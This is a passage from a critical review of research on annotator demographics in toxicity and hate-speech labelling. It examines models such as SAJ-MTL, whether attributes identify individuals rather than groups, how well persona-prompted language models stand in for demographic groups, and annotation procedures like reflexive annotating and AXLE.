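| Model | Hate speech | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Text only, trained on majority labels | 0.415 | 0.486 |
| Separate output for each annotator | 0.608 | 0.543 |
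| Attributes as ones and zeros | 0.687 | 0.616 |
| Attributes encoded by the language model | 0.699 | 0.628 |
| Socio-Contrastive Learning | 0.725 | 0.645 |
| The same without the contrastive penalty | 0.681 | 0.634 |

The last row is an ablation, a test that removes one component to see what it contributes. Without the contrastive penalty, the score fell by 0.044 on hate speech and 0.011 on toxicity. Over six training runs, the drop on hate speech is clearly larger than the variation between runs, while the drop on toxicity is borderline.

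The contribution of the demographic information is harder to measure because the text-only model is a very weak baseline. Flagging every text would give an F1 of about 0.60 on hate speech and 0.62 on toxicity, well above the text-only model's scores. The text-only model was also trained on majority labels, while the demographic models were trained on individual annotators' labels, so the difference in scores may not come from demographic information alone.

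When the researchers replaced Sentence-BERT with another language model, RoBERTa, the text-only score on hate speech rose to 0.702. Socio-Contrastive Learning scored 0.710, a difference well within the variation between runs. On toxicity, it still scored higher than the text-only model, 0.645 to 0.613. The evidence that demographics helped is therefore reasonable for toxicity but weak for hate speech.

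Zhang and Çöltekin argue that single attributes don't capture how social contexts interact, yet they report scores only for single-attribute groups, so readers can't tell whether the model predicts Black women's labels any better than an additive model would. Some of the scores are also based on few labels. On toxicity, the model's F1 was 0.904 for transgender annotators and 0.637 for other annotators, but the score for transgender annotators comes from 252 labels. On hate speech, the score for non-binary annotators comes from 64. The researchers warn against reading much into such figures.

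They also examined which attributes people with similar vectors shared. On the hate speech data, 63% of an annotator's 50 nearest neighbours had the same level of education, 2.6 times the 24% expected by chance. For race, the ratio was 1.2. They conclude that education is among the attributes most strongly associated with how people label. But about 69% of random pairs shared a race, so the ratio for race could not have exceeded 1.5. People who share attributes would also tend to have similar vectors before any training, because the attributes are the network's only input. Comparing the trained network with an untrained one would be more informative.

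### SAJ-MTL

In November 2026, Gupta and colleagues published Stakeholder-Aware Joint Multi-Task Learning (SAJ-MTL), a model based on the relationship between the annotator and the people a post is about. SAJ-MTL has one output for each annotator group and one for each target group, so it needs eight outputs for four racial groups and 60 for thirty. The more obvious design, with a separate output for each pair of annotator group and target group, would need 16 and 900, and many of those outputs would have almost no data.

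For a post x, an annotator group a and a target group t, the model first adds three sets of numbers:

z = h(x) + Wₐeₐ + Wₜeₜ

- h(x) represents the text.
- eₐ and eₜ are learned descriptions of the annotator's group and the target group.
- Wₐ and Wₜ convert these descriptions to the same length as h(x).

The output for the annotator's group and the output for the target group each compute scores from z, and the model adds them:

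score = gₐ(z) + gₜ(z)

It then converts the scores into a probability that members of group a would call the post toxic. When an Asian annotator labels a post about Black people, training adjusts only the shared parts, the parts for Asian annotators and the parts for Black targets.

Gupta and colleagues describe the structure as additive, but it can represent an interaction between annotator and target. Suppose gₐ is a weighted sum with weights vₐ. Then

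gₐ(z) = vₐ·h(x) + vₐ·Wₐeₐ + vₐ·Wₜeₜ

The last term multiplies a quantity specific to the annotator's group by one specific to the target group. The model can therefore learn that Black annotators judge posts about Black people differently than either their other labels or other people's labels would predict.

This pairs the races of two different people rather than combining one person's identities, so SAJ-MTL can't represent an interaction between an annotator's race and gender. It distinguishes annotators only by race, so it makes the same predictions for Black women as for Black men. By the same algebra, adding a component and an output for gender would create a term that multiplies race by gender. Gupta and colleagues leave intersectional identities to future work, and suggest that a later model might detect them as hidden groups in the data. The current model doesn't predict labels for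 the three racial groups that the team dropped before training.

#### Whose view counts

SAJ-MTL makes a prediction for every annotator group, and whoever runs it has to decide how to combine them. The combined probability is

Σₐ π(a, t) × probability for annotator group a

where the weights π(a, t) for each target group add up to 1. Suppose the model predicts that a post about Asian people has a 70% chance of seeming toxic to an Asian annotator, 50% to a Black annotator, 40% to a Latinx annotator and 30% to a White annotator. With equal weights the result is 47.5%, and the post stays up. If only Asian annotators count, it is 70%, and the post comes down.

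A company can change the weights without retraining the model, and it can publish them. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that someone could also use the weights to favour groups that are already privileged. For a post about Black women, a rule that counts only labels from annotators of the target's race would give Black men's labels the same weight as Black women's.

All the experiments used that matching rule. The table compares SAJ-MTL with two other models. One adds the annotator's group to the text, much as Fleisig and her co-authors did, and the other is given the target group but nothing about the annotator. Macro-F1 is the average of the groups' F1 scores. Recall is the share of posts the model flagged among those that annotators of the target's race called toxic.

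| | SAJ-MTL | Annotator's group in the text | Target group only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macro-F1 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Recall, Asian | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| Recall, Black | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Recall, Latinx | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| Recall, White | 0.57 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Largest gap in recall | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.29 |

SAJ-MTL improved recall for all four groups, and the gap narrowed because the three lower groups gained most. Training on every annotator's label worked only slightly better than training on each group's majority label (0.65 against 0.64). SAJ-MTL also outperformed the other models when a separate program predicted whom each post was about. In that test, its macro-F1 was 0.59 and its recall gap was 0.20, compared with 0.49 and 0.25 for the model with the annotator's group in the text.

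The difference between gaps of 0.17 and 0.23 could be due to chance. The dataset has 621 labels from Asian annotators on posts about Asian people, and only about a fifth of them were in the test set. Even if all of those test labels had been "toxic", the margin of error on the recall would be about ±9 percentage points. The improvement in macro-F1 is more convincing.

A good part of the gain probably comes from something in the design other than the annotator's race, though. White annotators supplied 76% of the labels on posts about White people, so the model given only the target was already learning mostly from their labels. Adding the annotator's race should therefore have helped least there. Yet recall for White annotators rose from 0.40 to 0.57, nearly as much as for Asian and Latinx annotators and more than for Black annotators.

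### Learning about groups or recognising people

A model that predicts an annotator's labels better when given her attributes may have learned how people like her tend to judge, or it may have learned only how she judges. If the training data contain only one Native Hawaiian woman in her sixties with a graduate degree, those attributes identify her uniquely, and the model can memorize her labeling habits without learning anything about Native Hawaiian women.

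*The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* started the dispute. As an example of the fallacy, it notes that White annotators may on average be more likely to call African American English toxic, but a particular White annotator may not be. The researchers took a sample of a large toxicity dataset, with 5,002 annotators in the sample, and trained a model with a separate output for each annotator. They then added a layer shared by everyone in the same group, such as all annotators aged 25 to 34. They tested such layers for gender, age, education and sexual orientation, one attribute at a time.

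The layers for real groups did not significantly improve predictions compared with having no group layers, or with a control in which annotators were shuffled among the groups at random. For most groups, the shuffled version had the highest average score.

The control is good because it separates the effect of demographics from the effect of a bigger model. But each annotator's output had already been trained on about 17 of that person's own labels, so the experiment shows only that one attribute added nothing to those labels, not that attributes are useless for predicting the labels of someone new. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test combinations of attributes, and they cite Crenshaw in suggesting that single-attribute groups may be too coarse.

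In their next study, *Beyond Demographics* (2025), Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues did use combinations of demographic attributes. They assembled five datasets with 2,614 annotators, covering intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, chatbot safety and sentiment. They trained a language model, Llama 3 8B, to predict individual ratings from the text alone, or from the text plus either the annotator's age, gender, race and education or an ID number, or both.

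For annotators whose other labels were in the training data, the attributes improved predictions a little, and the ID improved them much more. Adding the attributes to the ID made no further difference. For annotators who were not in the training data, the attributes gave almost no improvement over the text alone.

To find out why attributes had helped with familiar annotators, Orlikowski and colleagues compared people with a unique combination of the four attributes to people with one of the most common combinations. The gain was largest for the unique profiles, and there was no consistent gain for the common ones. They conclude that the model was using rare profiles as a substitute for an ID.

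That is probably right, but the comparison can't rule out a group effect. The unique profiles included a Black woman aged 25 to 29 with no education beyond high school and a non-binary Black person aged 18 to 24. An intersectional account predicts that such people will have distinctive views. Orlikowski and colleagues mention this possibility, noting that rare profiles might go with more influential personal experiences. When a group has only one member in the data, no analysis can separate that person's habits from the group's average.

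The common profiles are also poorly suited to detecting group effects. In the intimacy, offensiveness and politeness data, the five most common profiles all described White annotators, as did the single profile used for sentiment. A model that reads only the text already learns mainly from such annotators, so including their attributes could add little.

The result for new annotators is stronger evidence that demographics aren't useful, because the model can't recognize people it hasn't seen before. But the test sets contained only between 25 and 297 new people, and the results were averaged over all kinds of text, so the average could easily have hidden a real effect among Black women on posts about Black women.

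Other work has also found that a person's own record is more informative than their attributes. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) tried to predict Reddit users' verdicts on social norms from what they had revealed about themselves. Demographic statements were the most useful kind of disclosure, but they were less useful than five similar comments by the same user.

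#### The reply from 2026

Zhang and Çöltekin use the same toxicity dataset as *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* but reach the opposite conclusion, that richer combinations of attributes make a substantial contribution. They attribute the 2023 result to the model's design, arguing that a separate output for each annotator can't learn much from 20 labels or fewer. The objection is plausible for that design, but other models have learned from equally few labels per annotator. Fleisig and colleagues report that adding annotator IDs to jury learning reduced its average error on the same dataset from 0.81 to 0.61.

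A larger problem is that adding attributes to a profile describes an intersectional group better but also makes individual annotators easier to recognise. In the full toxicity dataset, *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* counts about 2,500 combinations of six attributes among 17,172 annotators, an average of seven people each. Fleisig and colleagues found that fewer than 9% of profiles belonged to more than one annotator once survey answers were included as well.

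Zhang and Çöltekin used different texts for training and testing but let the same annotators appear in both sets. For hate speech, 2,315 of the 2,316 annotators were in the training data. The model's scores therefore can't show whether it had learned about groups or individuals, and they aren't evidence against the 2025 finding that attributes stop helping to predict labels when the annotators are new to the model.

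### Testing on new members of a shared group

The distinction doesn't matter for some purposes, such as filling in labels that a company's own annotators skipped, where the company can use whatever predicts those annotators best. But recognising the three young Black women in its annotator pool doesn't help a company predict how young Black women among its users would react to a post.

To separate the two explanations, researchers need to test the model on annotators whose labels it has never seen, and each of those annotators must share a full profile with several people it has seen. They could divide the members of every combined group between training and testing, then train four versions of the model on individual labels:

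- one that sees only the text;
- one that adds a separate effect for each attribute;
- one that can also respond to combinations of attributes;
- one that can respond to combinations, but with whole profiles shuffled among the annotators.

If the second version predicts new people's labels better than the first, it has learned something about groups. If the third outperforms the second, it has learned an interaction effect. In the shuffled version, each person keeps one false profile throughout, so the model can still use a rare profile to identify someone from the training data, but the profile carries no true information about a group. Any advantage the shuffled version has over the text-only version therefore comes from recognising people.

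Part of this test needs no new data. In Zhang and Çöltekin's toxicity experiment, the published counts imply that 891 of the 2,656 test annotators were not in the training set. Scoring the predictions for those 891 separately would show whether the profile helps with annotators the model has not seen, although many of them may have profiles that nobody in the training set shares.

Results for DEM-MoE, a model from *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, hint that it might. The model sends each item to a few of its specialized subnetworks, depending on the text and the annotator. On the toxicity data, where training and test annotators overlapped by only 40%, it beat every rival in every group defined by a single attribute. But it also receives each annotator's identity, and the published scores combine annotators seen in training with new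 ones. Its creators say it does not explicitly represent intersectional identities.

DIVE, the dataset of image safety ratings, would suit the full test much better. Each of its 30 combinations of gender, age and ethnicity has about 21 raters, so those traits can't identify any one person. Researchers could train a model on 14 raters from each combination and test it on the other seven. Seven raters are too few for a firm conclusion about any one combination, but all 30 together would provide about 210 raters not used in training and more than 10,000 ratings.

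## Language models prompted to answer as members of a group

A company with no Muslim women among its annotators has no labels from them to train a model on. It could instead ask a ready-made language model to answer as a Muslim woman. This is sociodemographic prompting, which means telling a language model to answer as a person with stated demographic attributes. A prompt for a combined identity might read:

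> You are a Black woman aged 18 to 27 living in the United States. How offensive do you find the comment below, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very)? Reply with one number.

Language models are an appealing substitute for annotators from groups that are too small to recruit. A model can cheaply label thousands of posts for any combination of attributes, without anyone having to read the abuse. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* used labels from a language model to fill gaps in the demographic coverage of its training data. How much the labels helped depended on the structure of the dataset.

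### DIVE's simulated raters

*Whose View of Safety?* tested the method on all 30 of DIVE's combinations of gender, age and ethnicity. The team had a Gemma model with 4 billion parameters, small by 2025 standards, score each image from 0 to 4. They compared its scores with the human raters' using Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that is 1 if two sets of scores put the images in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

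The average correlation was 0.024 with no demographic information in the prompt and 0.23 when the prompt included gender, age and ethnicity. Ignoring ties, the model ordered pairs of images as the human raters did 51% of the time without this information and about 62% of the time with it.

The improvement may have little to do with demographics, because only the demographic prompt specified that 0 meant safe and 4 meant very unsafe. Without that information, a small model that sometimes used 4 for "safe" would have a correlation near zero with everyone's ratings. The correlation rose by between 0.19 and 0.23 for each gender, age band and ethnicity, as it would if the model were using the scale correctly more often.

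A fairer baseline prompt would explain the scale but leave out the identity. Comparing each simulated group's scores with a different group's ratings would also help. If the scores simulated for young Black women matched older White men's ratings as well as they matched young Black women's, the profile would have added nothing.

Adding five example ratings to the prompt made no difference on average. In the published template, each example pairs a score with the text used to generate an image ("a tea farmer" gets a 3) but doesn't include the image, so the model had little to learn from.

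### Longer profiles

In *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (July 2026), Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim tested every combination of the attributes recorded in five datasets. They used five open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters, all released by early 2025. For four of the tasks, they measured the models' agreement with human labels using a version of Cohen's kappa that gives partial credit for near misses.

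The method did best on toxicity, where the dataset has eight attributes and therefore 255 combinations. Mistral's agreement rose from 0.276 with no attributes to 0.323 when the prompt gave LGBTQ status and political affiliation. Qwen's rose from 0.157 to 0.294 with age, LGBTQ status and the importance of religion. No model did best with all eight attributes.

In 12 of the 25 model-task pairs, no combination of demographic attributes beat a prompt without demographics. Results were worst on the politeness task, where adding race to the prompt lowered Llama's agreement from 0.349 to 0.252 and DeepSeek's from 0.244 to 0.101.

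Kamruzzaman and colleagues conclude that agreement peaks at one to three attributes, although Llama on emotions and DeepSeek on sentiment did best with four or five. The peak is also partly due to how they compared prompts. They report the best result for each number of attributes, and there are 56 ways to choose three attributes out of eight but only one way to choose all eight. The best of 56 noisy scores will usually beat a single score. Comparing the full profile with no profile avoids this problem, and the full profile doesn't do well in that comparison either. On toxicity, they report a statistically significant degradation for most models.

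The study combined attributes in its prompts but scored each type of prompt across all the annotators, so it can't show whether a model prompted to answer as a Black woman matched Black women's labels. The researchers acknowledge that their analysis doesn't capture intersectional identities.

They also examined what made an attribute useful. Attributes tended to help when the groups they define reacted to the same words in similar ways, as racial groups did on toxicity. Gender didn't help on offensiveness, where men and women reacted to different words. If this pattern is real, it counts against the method, because a profile is supposed to help most where groups differ. But some of the correlations behind it are based on only five attributes.

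### Profiles that barely change the label

A profile might also fail to help a model because it hardly affects the model's answers. In *Testing LLMs' Sensitivity to Sociodemographics in Offensive Speech Detection*, Draetta, Lo and colleagues gave five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters every combination of an annotator's gender, race and politics. The models labelled 627 posts as offensive or not, and the researchers compared these labels with 3,094 labels from 176 people.

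Llama, the most accurate of the five models, gave the same label 97.5% of the time whether it was prompted with the full profile or with no profile. For Black conservative women, the group with the largest difference, labels given with the full profile matched those given with race alone in 93% of cases. No improvement in accuracy remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Yet the people who labelled these posts differed, and more conservative annotators were more likely to rate African American English as toxic.

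Larger models don't seem to solve the problem. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* tested 56 demographic profiles, each combining gender, age, ethnicity, education and region, on tweets that might be sexist. Its models included GPT-4o and a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, both from 2024. Giving the models these profiles often failed to improve their agreement with human labels and sometimes reduced it. The profiles may have had little to add, since demographics explained only about 8% of the variation in the human labels.

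### Groups that the method helps or hurts

An average near zero can hide gains for some groups and losses for others. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, September 2026) examined each group separately. The study tested 23 versions of open models from five families, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, released between 2024 and late 2025. The models rated how offensive, polite or intimate a text was on a five-point scale, and the demographic profiles in their prompts gave one or two attributes.

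The researchers recorded the probability that a model gave to each of the five answers, and compared this with the ratings that members of the group had given the same text:

similarity = 1 − distance / 4

The distance is the amount of probability that must move to make the two distributions match, multiplied by the number of steps it moves. If a model puts all its probability on 4 and every Black woman chose 3, the distance is 1 and the similarity is 0.75. The effect of a profile is the similarity when the prompt includes the profile minus the similarity when it doesn't.

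For instruction-tuned models, which are trained further to follow requests, including demographic profiles in the prompt slightly improved the match with White annotators and men but worsened it with women, Asian annotators and Black annotators. The largest decline was for Black women on offensiveness (−0.087, 95% interval −0.132 to −0.051). A company seeking Black women's views on offensive comments would, on average, have done better without the profile.

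The first column of the table gives the difference between each group's average offensiveness rating and the average for all annotators. The second gives the change the profile caused in the instruction-tuned models' ratings. Both columns use a scale from 0 to 1, where one step on the five-point rating scale equals 0.25.

| | People's difference from average | Change caused by the profile |
|---|---|---|
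| White men | −0.008 | −0.025 |
| White women | −0.019 | +0.005 |
| Asian men | +0.016 | +0.001 |
| Asian women | −0.010 | +0.043 |
| Black men | +0.061 | +0.063 |
| Black women | +0.061 | +0.104 |

Much of the error for Black women comes from gender. Black women and Black men gave equally high ratings, and White women's ratings were slightly lower than White men's. But in all three racial groups, the models' ratings were 0.03 to 0.04 higher when the profile described a woman than when it described a man. The interaction effect for Black women, measured against White annotators, was about 0.01 for both people and models. The models therefore erred by somewhat exaggerating a real racial difference and adding a gender difference that the annotators didn't show, rather than by missing something specific to Black women.

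The profile for Black men shifted the models' ratings by almost exactly the right amount, but made them match Black men's ratings less closely. This could happen if the models already rated comments as more offensive than people did without a profile, because a correct upward shift would then move them further from the human ratings.

Without a profile, the models rated politeness at 0.38, below the human average of 0.58. Adding a profile tended to raise the ratings, which improved the match even though only five of the 11 profiles moved the ratings in the direction the group actually differed. The similarity score therefore depends partly on how strictly a model rates all texts, regardless of the profile.

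Occhipinti and colleagues suspect that instruction tuning causes the uneven results. They could test 11 models both before and after tuning, and before tuning, profiles improved the match for every group. But a company would gain little by going back to the untuned versions, because profiles raised their similarity by only 0.014 on average, and without profiles they scored 0.077 lower than the tuned versions.

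Larger models matched people's ratings better overall, but they gained no more from profiles than smaller ones did. None of these studies tested the strongest commercial models of 2026, which may do better. When the prompt was reworded as an interview in which the model stated its own identity, the effect of profiles on instruction-tuned models became negative for all 16 single-attribute groups.

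### Misportrayal and flattening

*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) traces such failures to how developers train language models. People rarely state their identity in what they write online, and a text that mentions blind people may well have a sighted author. A model that answers as a blind person may therefore reproduce what other people write about blindness, which the researchers call misportrayal.

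To test for it, the researchers recruited 3,200 people across 16 identities, including Black women, Black men, White women and White men. Some participants answered questions as themselves, and others answered as they imagined a member of another group would. They put the same questions to four models from 2023, including GPT-4, and checked which set of human answers the models' answers resembled more. With six measures of similarity for each model, this gave 24 comparisons per identity.

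When asked what it is like to belong to the group, the models gave answers significantly closer to outsiders' imitations than to members' own answers in 18 of the 24 comparisons for people with impaired vision, 16 for non-binary people and 23 for White people. The problem therefore isn't limited to minorities. Asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 mentioned being unable to see images of crowds at the border.

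Wang and colleagues found no misportrayal in labelling tasks, where identity made little difference to people's or models' answers. This offers some reassurance to companies that want toxicity labels, but the toxicity test used only three posts and compared only racial groups. They consider labelling one of the more acceptable uses of the method, for example when a dataset would be too expensive to label by hand.

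Replacing "a Black woman" in the prompt with a name such as Ebony Washington often brought the models' answers closer to those of Black women, and names had a similar effect for Black men. This fits the proposed cause, because authors' names appear next to their writing more often than their race does. But a name can't indicate that someone is non-binary or blind.

The paper's second claim is that models flatten groups by giving answers that vary less than the members' own. The researchers collected 100 answers to each question from each group and each model, and sorted them into five categories. Answers from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 typically fell into only three. In nearly every comparison, the models' answers varied less than people's. Raising GPT-4's temperature, which makes its output more random, produced nonsense before the answers varied in meaning as much as people's did.

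A language model prompted to answer as "a woman" may flatten the group by leaving out how Black women differ from White women. If the prompt names an intersectional group, such as "a Black woman", the answers may still leave out how Black women differ from one another.

Wang and colleagues attribute the problem to the training objective, cross-entropy, which they say rewards the likelier answer, but this explanation is incomplete. If 60% of a group would call a post offensive, a model that predicts 60% has an average loss of 0.67, while one that predicts 99% has a loss of 1.85. Reproducing the group's disagreement therefore gives the lower loss. Instruction tuning is a more likely cause. Occhipinti and colleagues measured how evenly models spread their probability over the five answers, from 0 for a single answer to 1 for an equal spread. The average was 0.92 before instruction tuning and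 0.27 after it. Some of the earlier spread may have reflected a lack of knowledge, but a model that puts nearly all its probability on one answer can't represent a divided group.

The third objection is that identity prompts encourage people to treat identities as fixed sets of traits. GPT-4 produced greetings such as "Hey girl!" when told to speak as a Black woman. Researchers who only want varied answers can avoid this by prompting with personality types or invented hobbies, which produced at least as much variety as demographic prompts.

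Wang and colleagues make no claim about models fine-tuned on text linked to its writers' identities. Such fine-tuning would address the cause of misportrayal, since the model would learn from what members of the group wrote themselves. But it requires labels from those members, and attributes barely improved the fine-tuned Llama model's predictions of new annotators' labels in the previous section.

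### Checking labels for sparse groups

To find out whether synthetic labels represent a group, a company has to compare them with labels from the group's members. But it most wants synthetic labels for the groups with the fewest members to provide labels for that comparison.

The studies of prompting also had too few annotators from some groups. Occhipinti and colleagues dropped non-binary and Hispanic or Latino annotators because there were too few, and limited themselves to two attributes for the same reason. Even then, many texts had a rating from only one Black or Asian annotator. Draetta and colleagues left out the five annotators who didn't identify as Black or White. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* removed 69 of its 725 annotators for having rare attributes, including all three who were Middle Eastern. Each decision is understandable,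 but the studies therefore provide no evidence that prompting works for the people they excluded.

In the September results, profiles helped White men and did the most harm for Black women. This casts doubt on one response, which is to test the method on larger groups and assume that it works equally well for smaller ones.

Generating more synthetic labels doesn't correct a model's error about a group's views. If a model calls a post offensive in 600 of 1,000 attempts, the 95% margin of error is about ±3 percentage points, but that margin describes only how consistently the model answers. If 40% of the group would call the post offensive, the model's estimate is 20 points too high, and further attempts will narrow the margin without correcting the estimate.

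The problem is only partly circular, because a company doesn't need human labels for every post. It could recruit members of a group to label 200 posts, compare the model's labels with theirs, and use the model on a million other posts if it does well. The panel still needs enough people, because a panel of a few people who happen to be strict will make the whole group look strict, however many posts they label.

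Some groups are also easier to recruit than their absence from datasets suggests. Wang and colleagues collected 100 answers per question from non-binary people through Prolific, which DIVE's team also used. Finding 100 non-binary South Asians over 44 would be much harder, and a company may have no way to check synthetic labels for a group like that.

The company could still use the model to choose which posts to show to the few members it can reach. Draetta and colleagues cite earlier work in which sociodemographic prompting helped identify ambiguous texts, even though it did not reliably improve the labels. Annotators can correct the model when it wrongly selects a post, but they will never see a harmful post that it wrongly predicts nobody will mind. Including some randomly chosen posts would help the company estimate how often the model misses harmful ones.

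## Asking annotators about experience as well as category

An annotator can tell a company that she is a Muslim woman without the company learning whether strangers have ever abused her for wearing a hijab. That experience might predict how she will judge a post about hijabs better than her age or education would. Wang and colleagues found that only seven of the 135 hate speech datasets in *Web(er) of Hate* report annotators' earlier experience with the subject, social media or online abuse.

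### A better form

For *SLAyiNG*, Veloso, Hirlimann and colleagues (2025) collected 3,405 harmless sentences containing queer slang, such as "throw shade" (to insult someone subtly). They labelled the sentences themselves, then had 33 volunteers check a sample. Each volunteer judged whether a definition fitted the term, whether the sentence was harmful, and whether its author seemed to belong to the group in question.

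The volunteers' form avoids several problems of earlier questionnaires. The gender question offers "male", "female", "non-binary" and a write-in box, where one person wrote "trans masculine". A separate question asks whether the person is trans, so a trans woman doesn't have to choose between "trans" and "woman". People can select several sexualities or write in their own. The form also asks how well they understand queer slang, how often they use it, and how likely they are to say three particular phrases.

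The slang questions were useful because people can belong to a community without knowing its vocabulary. About a quarter of the volunteers were not confident that they understood queer slang, and only about a quarter were likely to say "to serve face". The team excluded one further person who knew little English and didn't know the slang.

But the form has no question about race or ethnicity, so nobody can tell from the answers whether any Black or Latine volunteers checked the terms. Many of the terms come from Black and Latine drag and trans communities, and Veloso and colleagues found that language models were worse at predicting text containing those communities' slang.

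Letting annotators choose several answers helps only if analysts keep those answers. *Who and What?* reanalysed a hate speech dataset that recorded more than one sexuality or religion for some annotators, and it removed those annotators from its analysis. It would have kept a person who ticked only "bisexual" but dropped one who ticked both "bisexual" and "queer".

### Asking about abuse

*ToxiREX* (2026), a multilingual dataset of toxic comments, reports how much toxic language its 17 annotators had seen and how often they had been its target. Of the 16 who answered, 11 had never been targeted and two had been targeted extensively. One annotator reported an "average" amount of experience as a target but none as a viewer, so annotators may have understood the questions differently. A more specific question, such as whether anyone has insulted the annotator online because of their religion,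 would be easier to interpret.

There is some evidence that such experience affects judgements. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated how harmful 150 chatbot prompts were, from 0 to 100. People with more experience of online toxicity tended to give higher ratings, and this experience was one of the strongest predictors among the raters' traits. The procedure for choosing predictors left out race and sexual orientation.

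Race and sexual orientation are still relevant. Raters who weren't straight reported more experience of toxicity, so the experience question may already capture part of what sexual orientation would have predicted. Race mattered in combination with the content of a prompt, for example when the prompt involved harm to children.

Together, the traits explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings, or 7% with interactions between traits. Most of the variation was between prompts, so traits could never have explained a large share. A more serious problem is that the model of traits has a term for each prompt but none for each rater. A few strict raters who had also suffered abuse could therefore make the link between abuse and strict ratings look much more certain than it is.

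### Reflexive annotating

A form collects the same facts whatever the annotator is about to read. Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026), in *Label from Somewhere*, instead asked people which parts of their identity mattered for a particular passage, a procedure they call reflexive annotating. Thirty crowdworkers judged the fairness of two texts, a job advertisement for a secretary and an advertisement for a beauty product:

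1. The worker states their ethnicity, gender and ability.
2. They note how each of these has helped or hindered them, for example at work or in education.
3. They rate how fair each text is.
4. They reread the text, highlight passages that seem fair or unfair, and attach one or more "identity facets" to each. They can choose from a list of 11 facets, such as class, religion and native language, or add their own.
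5. They briefly explain how those facets shaped their reading.

The list is a compromise, because Arzberger and colleagues found in early trials that asking people to define their identities entirely in their own words risked overwhelming them.

One white non-binary worker called the job advertisement misogynist and objected to its mention of confidence, writing that "women and people who present as women" already face a lot of pressure from society. The worker added two facets that weren't on the list, being a feminist and having been assigned female at birth. An analyst who had only the answers "white" and "non-binary" would have counted the worker separately from women, although the judgement drew on an experience the worker shared with women.

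The explanations also show differences within a combined group. One Black woman thought the beauty advertisement treated non-white skin as inferior. Another wrote that its promise of "flawless fairness" made her feel good, because she was unhappy with her skin.

The facets that annotators attached are less informative than their explanations. One woman wrote that people on low incomes might feel excluded by luxury products, and that gender norms push ideals of beauty, but she attached only the facet "gender". A researcher who counted facets would have missed her point about class.

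The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the procedure changes people's labels. One worker rated the job advertisement "very fair" and later noticed that its requirement for native English speakers could exclude fluent bilingual people, but anyone asked to read the text a second time might have noticed that. The texts also contained deliberate cues about gender, which made the texts easy to connect with identity.

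#### Emotional costs

Some workers found the task upsetting. A man of White and Black Caribbean heritage said that remembering his childhood could be "a little bit emotional". A white woman felt guilty when she thought about her advantages, and another was uncomfortable sharing intimate information until she received assurances about her data. Other workers wrote almost nothing, including a man who explained a passage with only the word "Women". Arzberger and colleagues interpret such answers as workers choosing to withdraw from the task, though some may just have been in a hurry.

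These accounts may understate the distress. Arzberger and colleagues invited all 30 workers to a follow-up interview, but only five took part, and those who had found the task most painful had good reason to decline.

### AXLE: a conversation before labelling

In reflexive annotating, people explain a judgement after making it. Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026), in *Activating the Annotator*, try to bring relevant experience to mind beforehand. Their procedure is called AXLE:

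1. The annotator describes their connection to a topic: immigration, religion, or gender and sexuality.
2. They read a short story about a public dispute. In the one about religion, a bakery celebrates a minority holiday and faces a boycott.
3. A chatbot asks about their own life, in a conversation of up to five turns. It tries to cover seven areas, including class, language, race and disability, without naming them.
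4. A language model turns the answers into a first-person account of at least 120 words. The annotator reviews it and can reopen it while labelling.
5. They rate ten posts from 1 (not harmful) to 5 (clearly harmful), explain each rating, and say how relevant their identity or experience felt. Munir and colleagues call this last score "identity resonance".

The study had 104 participants and 30 posts, ten for each topic. A control group labelled the same posts without the story, conversation or account, and described their connection to the topic only afterwards.

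| | AXLE | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 60 | 44 |
| Identity resonance | 3.35 | 2.94 |
| Harm rating | 3.12 | 2.78 |
| Entropy of harm ratings | 2.05 | 1.88 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.066 | 0.111 |

Entropy measures how spread out a post's ratings are, from 0 if everyone gives the same rating to 2.32 if people use all five ratings equally. People who went through AXLE found the posts more relevant to themselves and more harmful, and disagreed about them slightly more.

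Their explanations changed too. In a sample of 24 people, 51% of the explanations in the AXLE group drew on the writer's experience, group membership or familiarity with that kind of rhetoric, compared with 21% in the control group. Some people drew on attributes they had not been recruited for. For example, straight men who labelled the posts about gender mentioned their class and where they grew up.

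#### Recruiting by identity alone

Half of the participants had a background that Munir and colleagues considered relevant to their topic, such as having migrated. These participants found the posts more relevant to themselves than the others did (3.38 against 2.97), but the two groups' harm ratings did not differ significantly.

This result is uncertain. The published averages put the gap in harm ratings at about 0.13 points, but the margin of error is roughly ±0.3, judging by the precision of the study's other comparisons. The true gap could therefore be as large as the effect of AXLE. Combining topics could also hide differences, because Suvarna and colleagues found that members of some targeted groups saw more harm than outsiders did, while members of others saw less.

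The recruitment groups were also coarse. For gender and sexuality, "relevant experience" covered straight women as well as gay men. For religion, it covered Buddhists and Hindus as well as Muslims, although several of the posts were recognizably about Muslims. The study therefore gives little reason to think that recruiting Muslim women to judge posts about Muslim women would make no difference.

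#### Why did the harm ratings rise?

Munir and colleagues suggest that AXLE activates knowledge people already have. Participants may instead have worked out what the study expected. Someone who has just told a chatbot about discrimination may feel that calling the next post harmless would be inconsistent or disappoint the researchers.

Munir and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, and their main evidence against it is the entropy result. They argue that agreement would have risen if AXLE had pushed everyone towards the same answer. But some people respond to a hint more than others. Suppose ten people would all rate a post 2, and a hint persuades five of them to say 3. The average rises by half a point and entropy goes from 0 to 1, though nobody has drawn on any experience.

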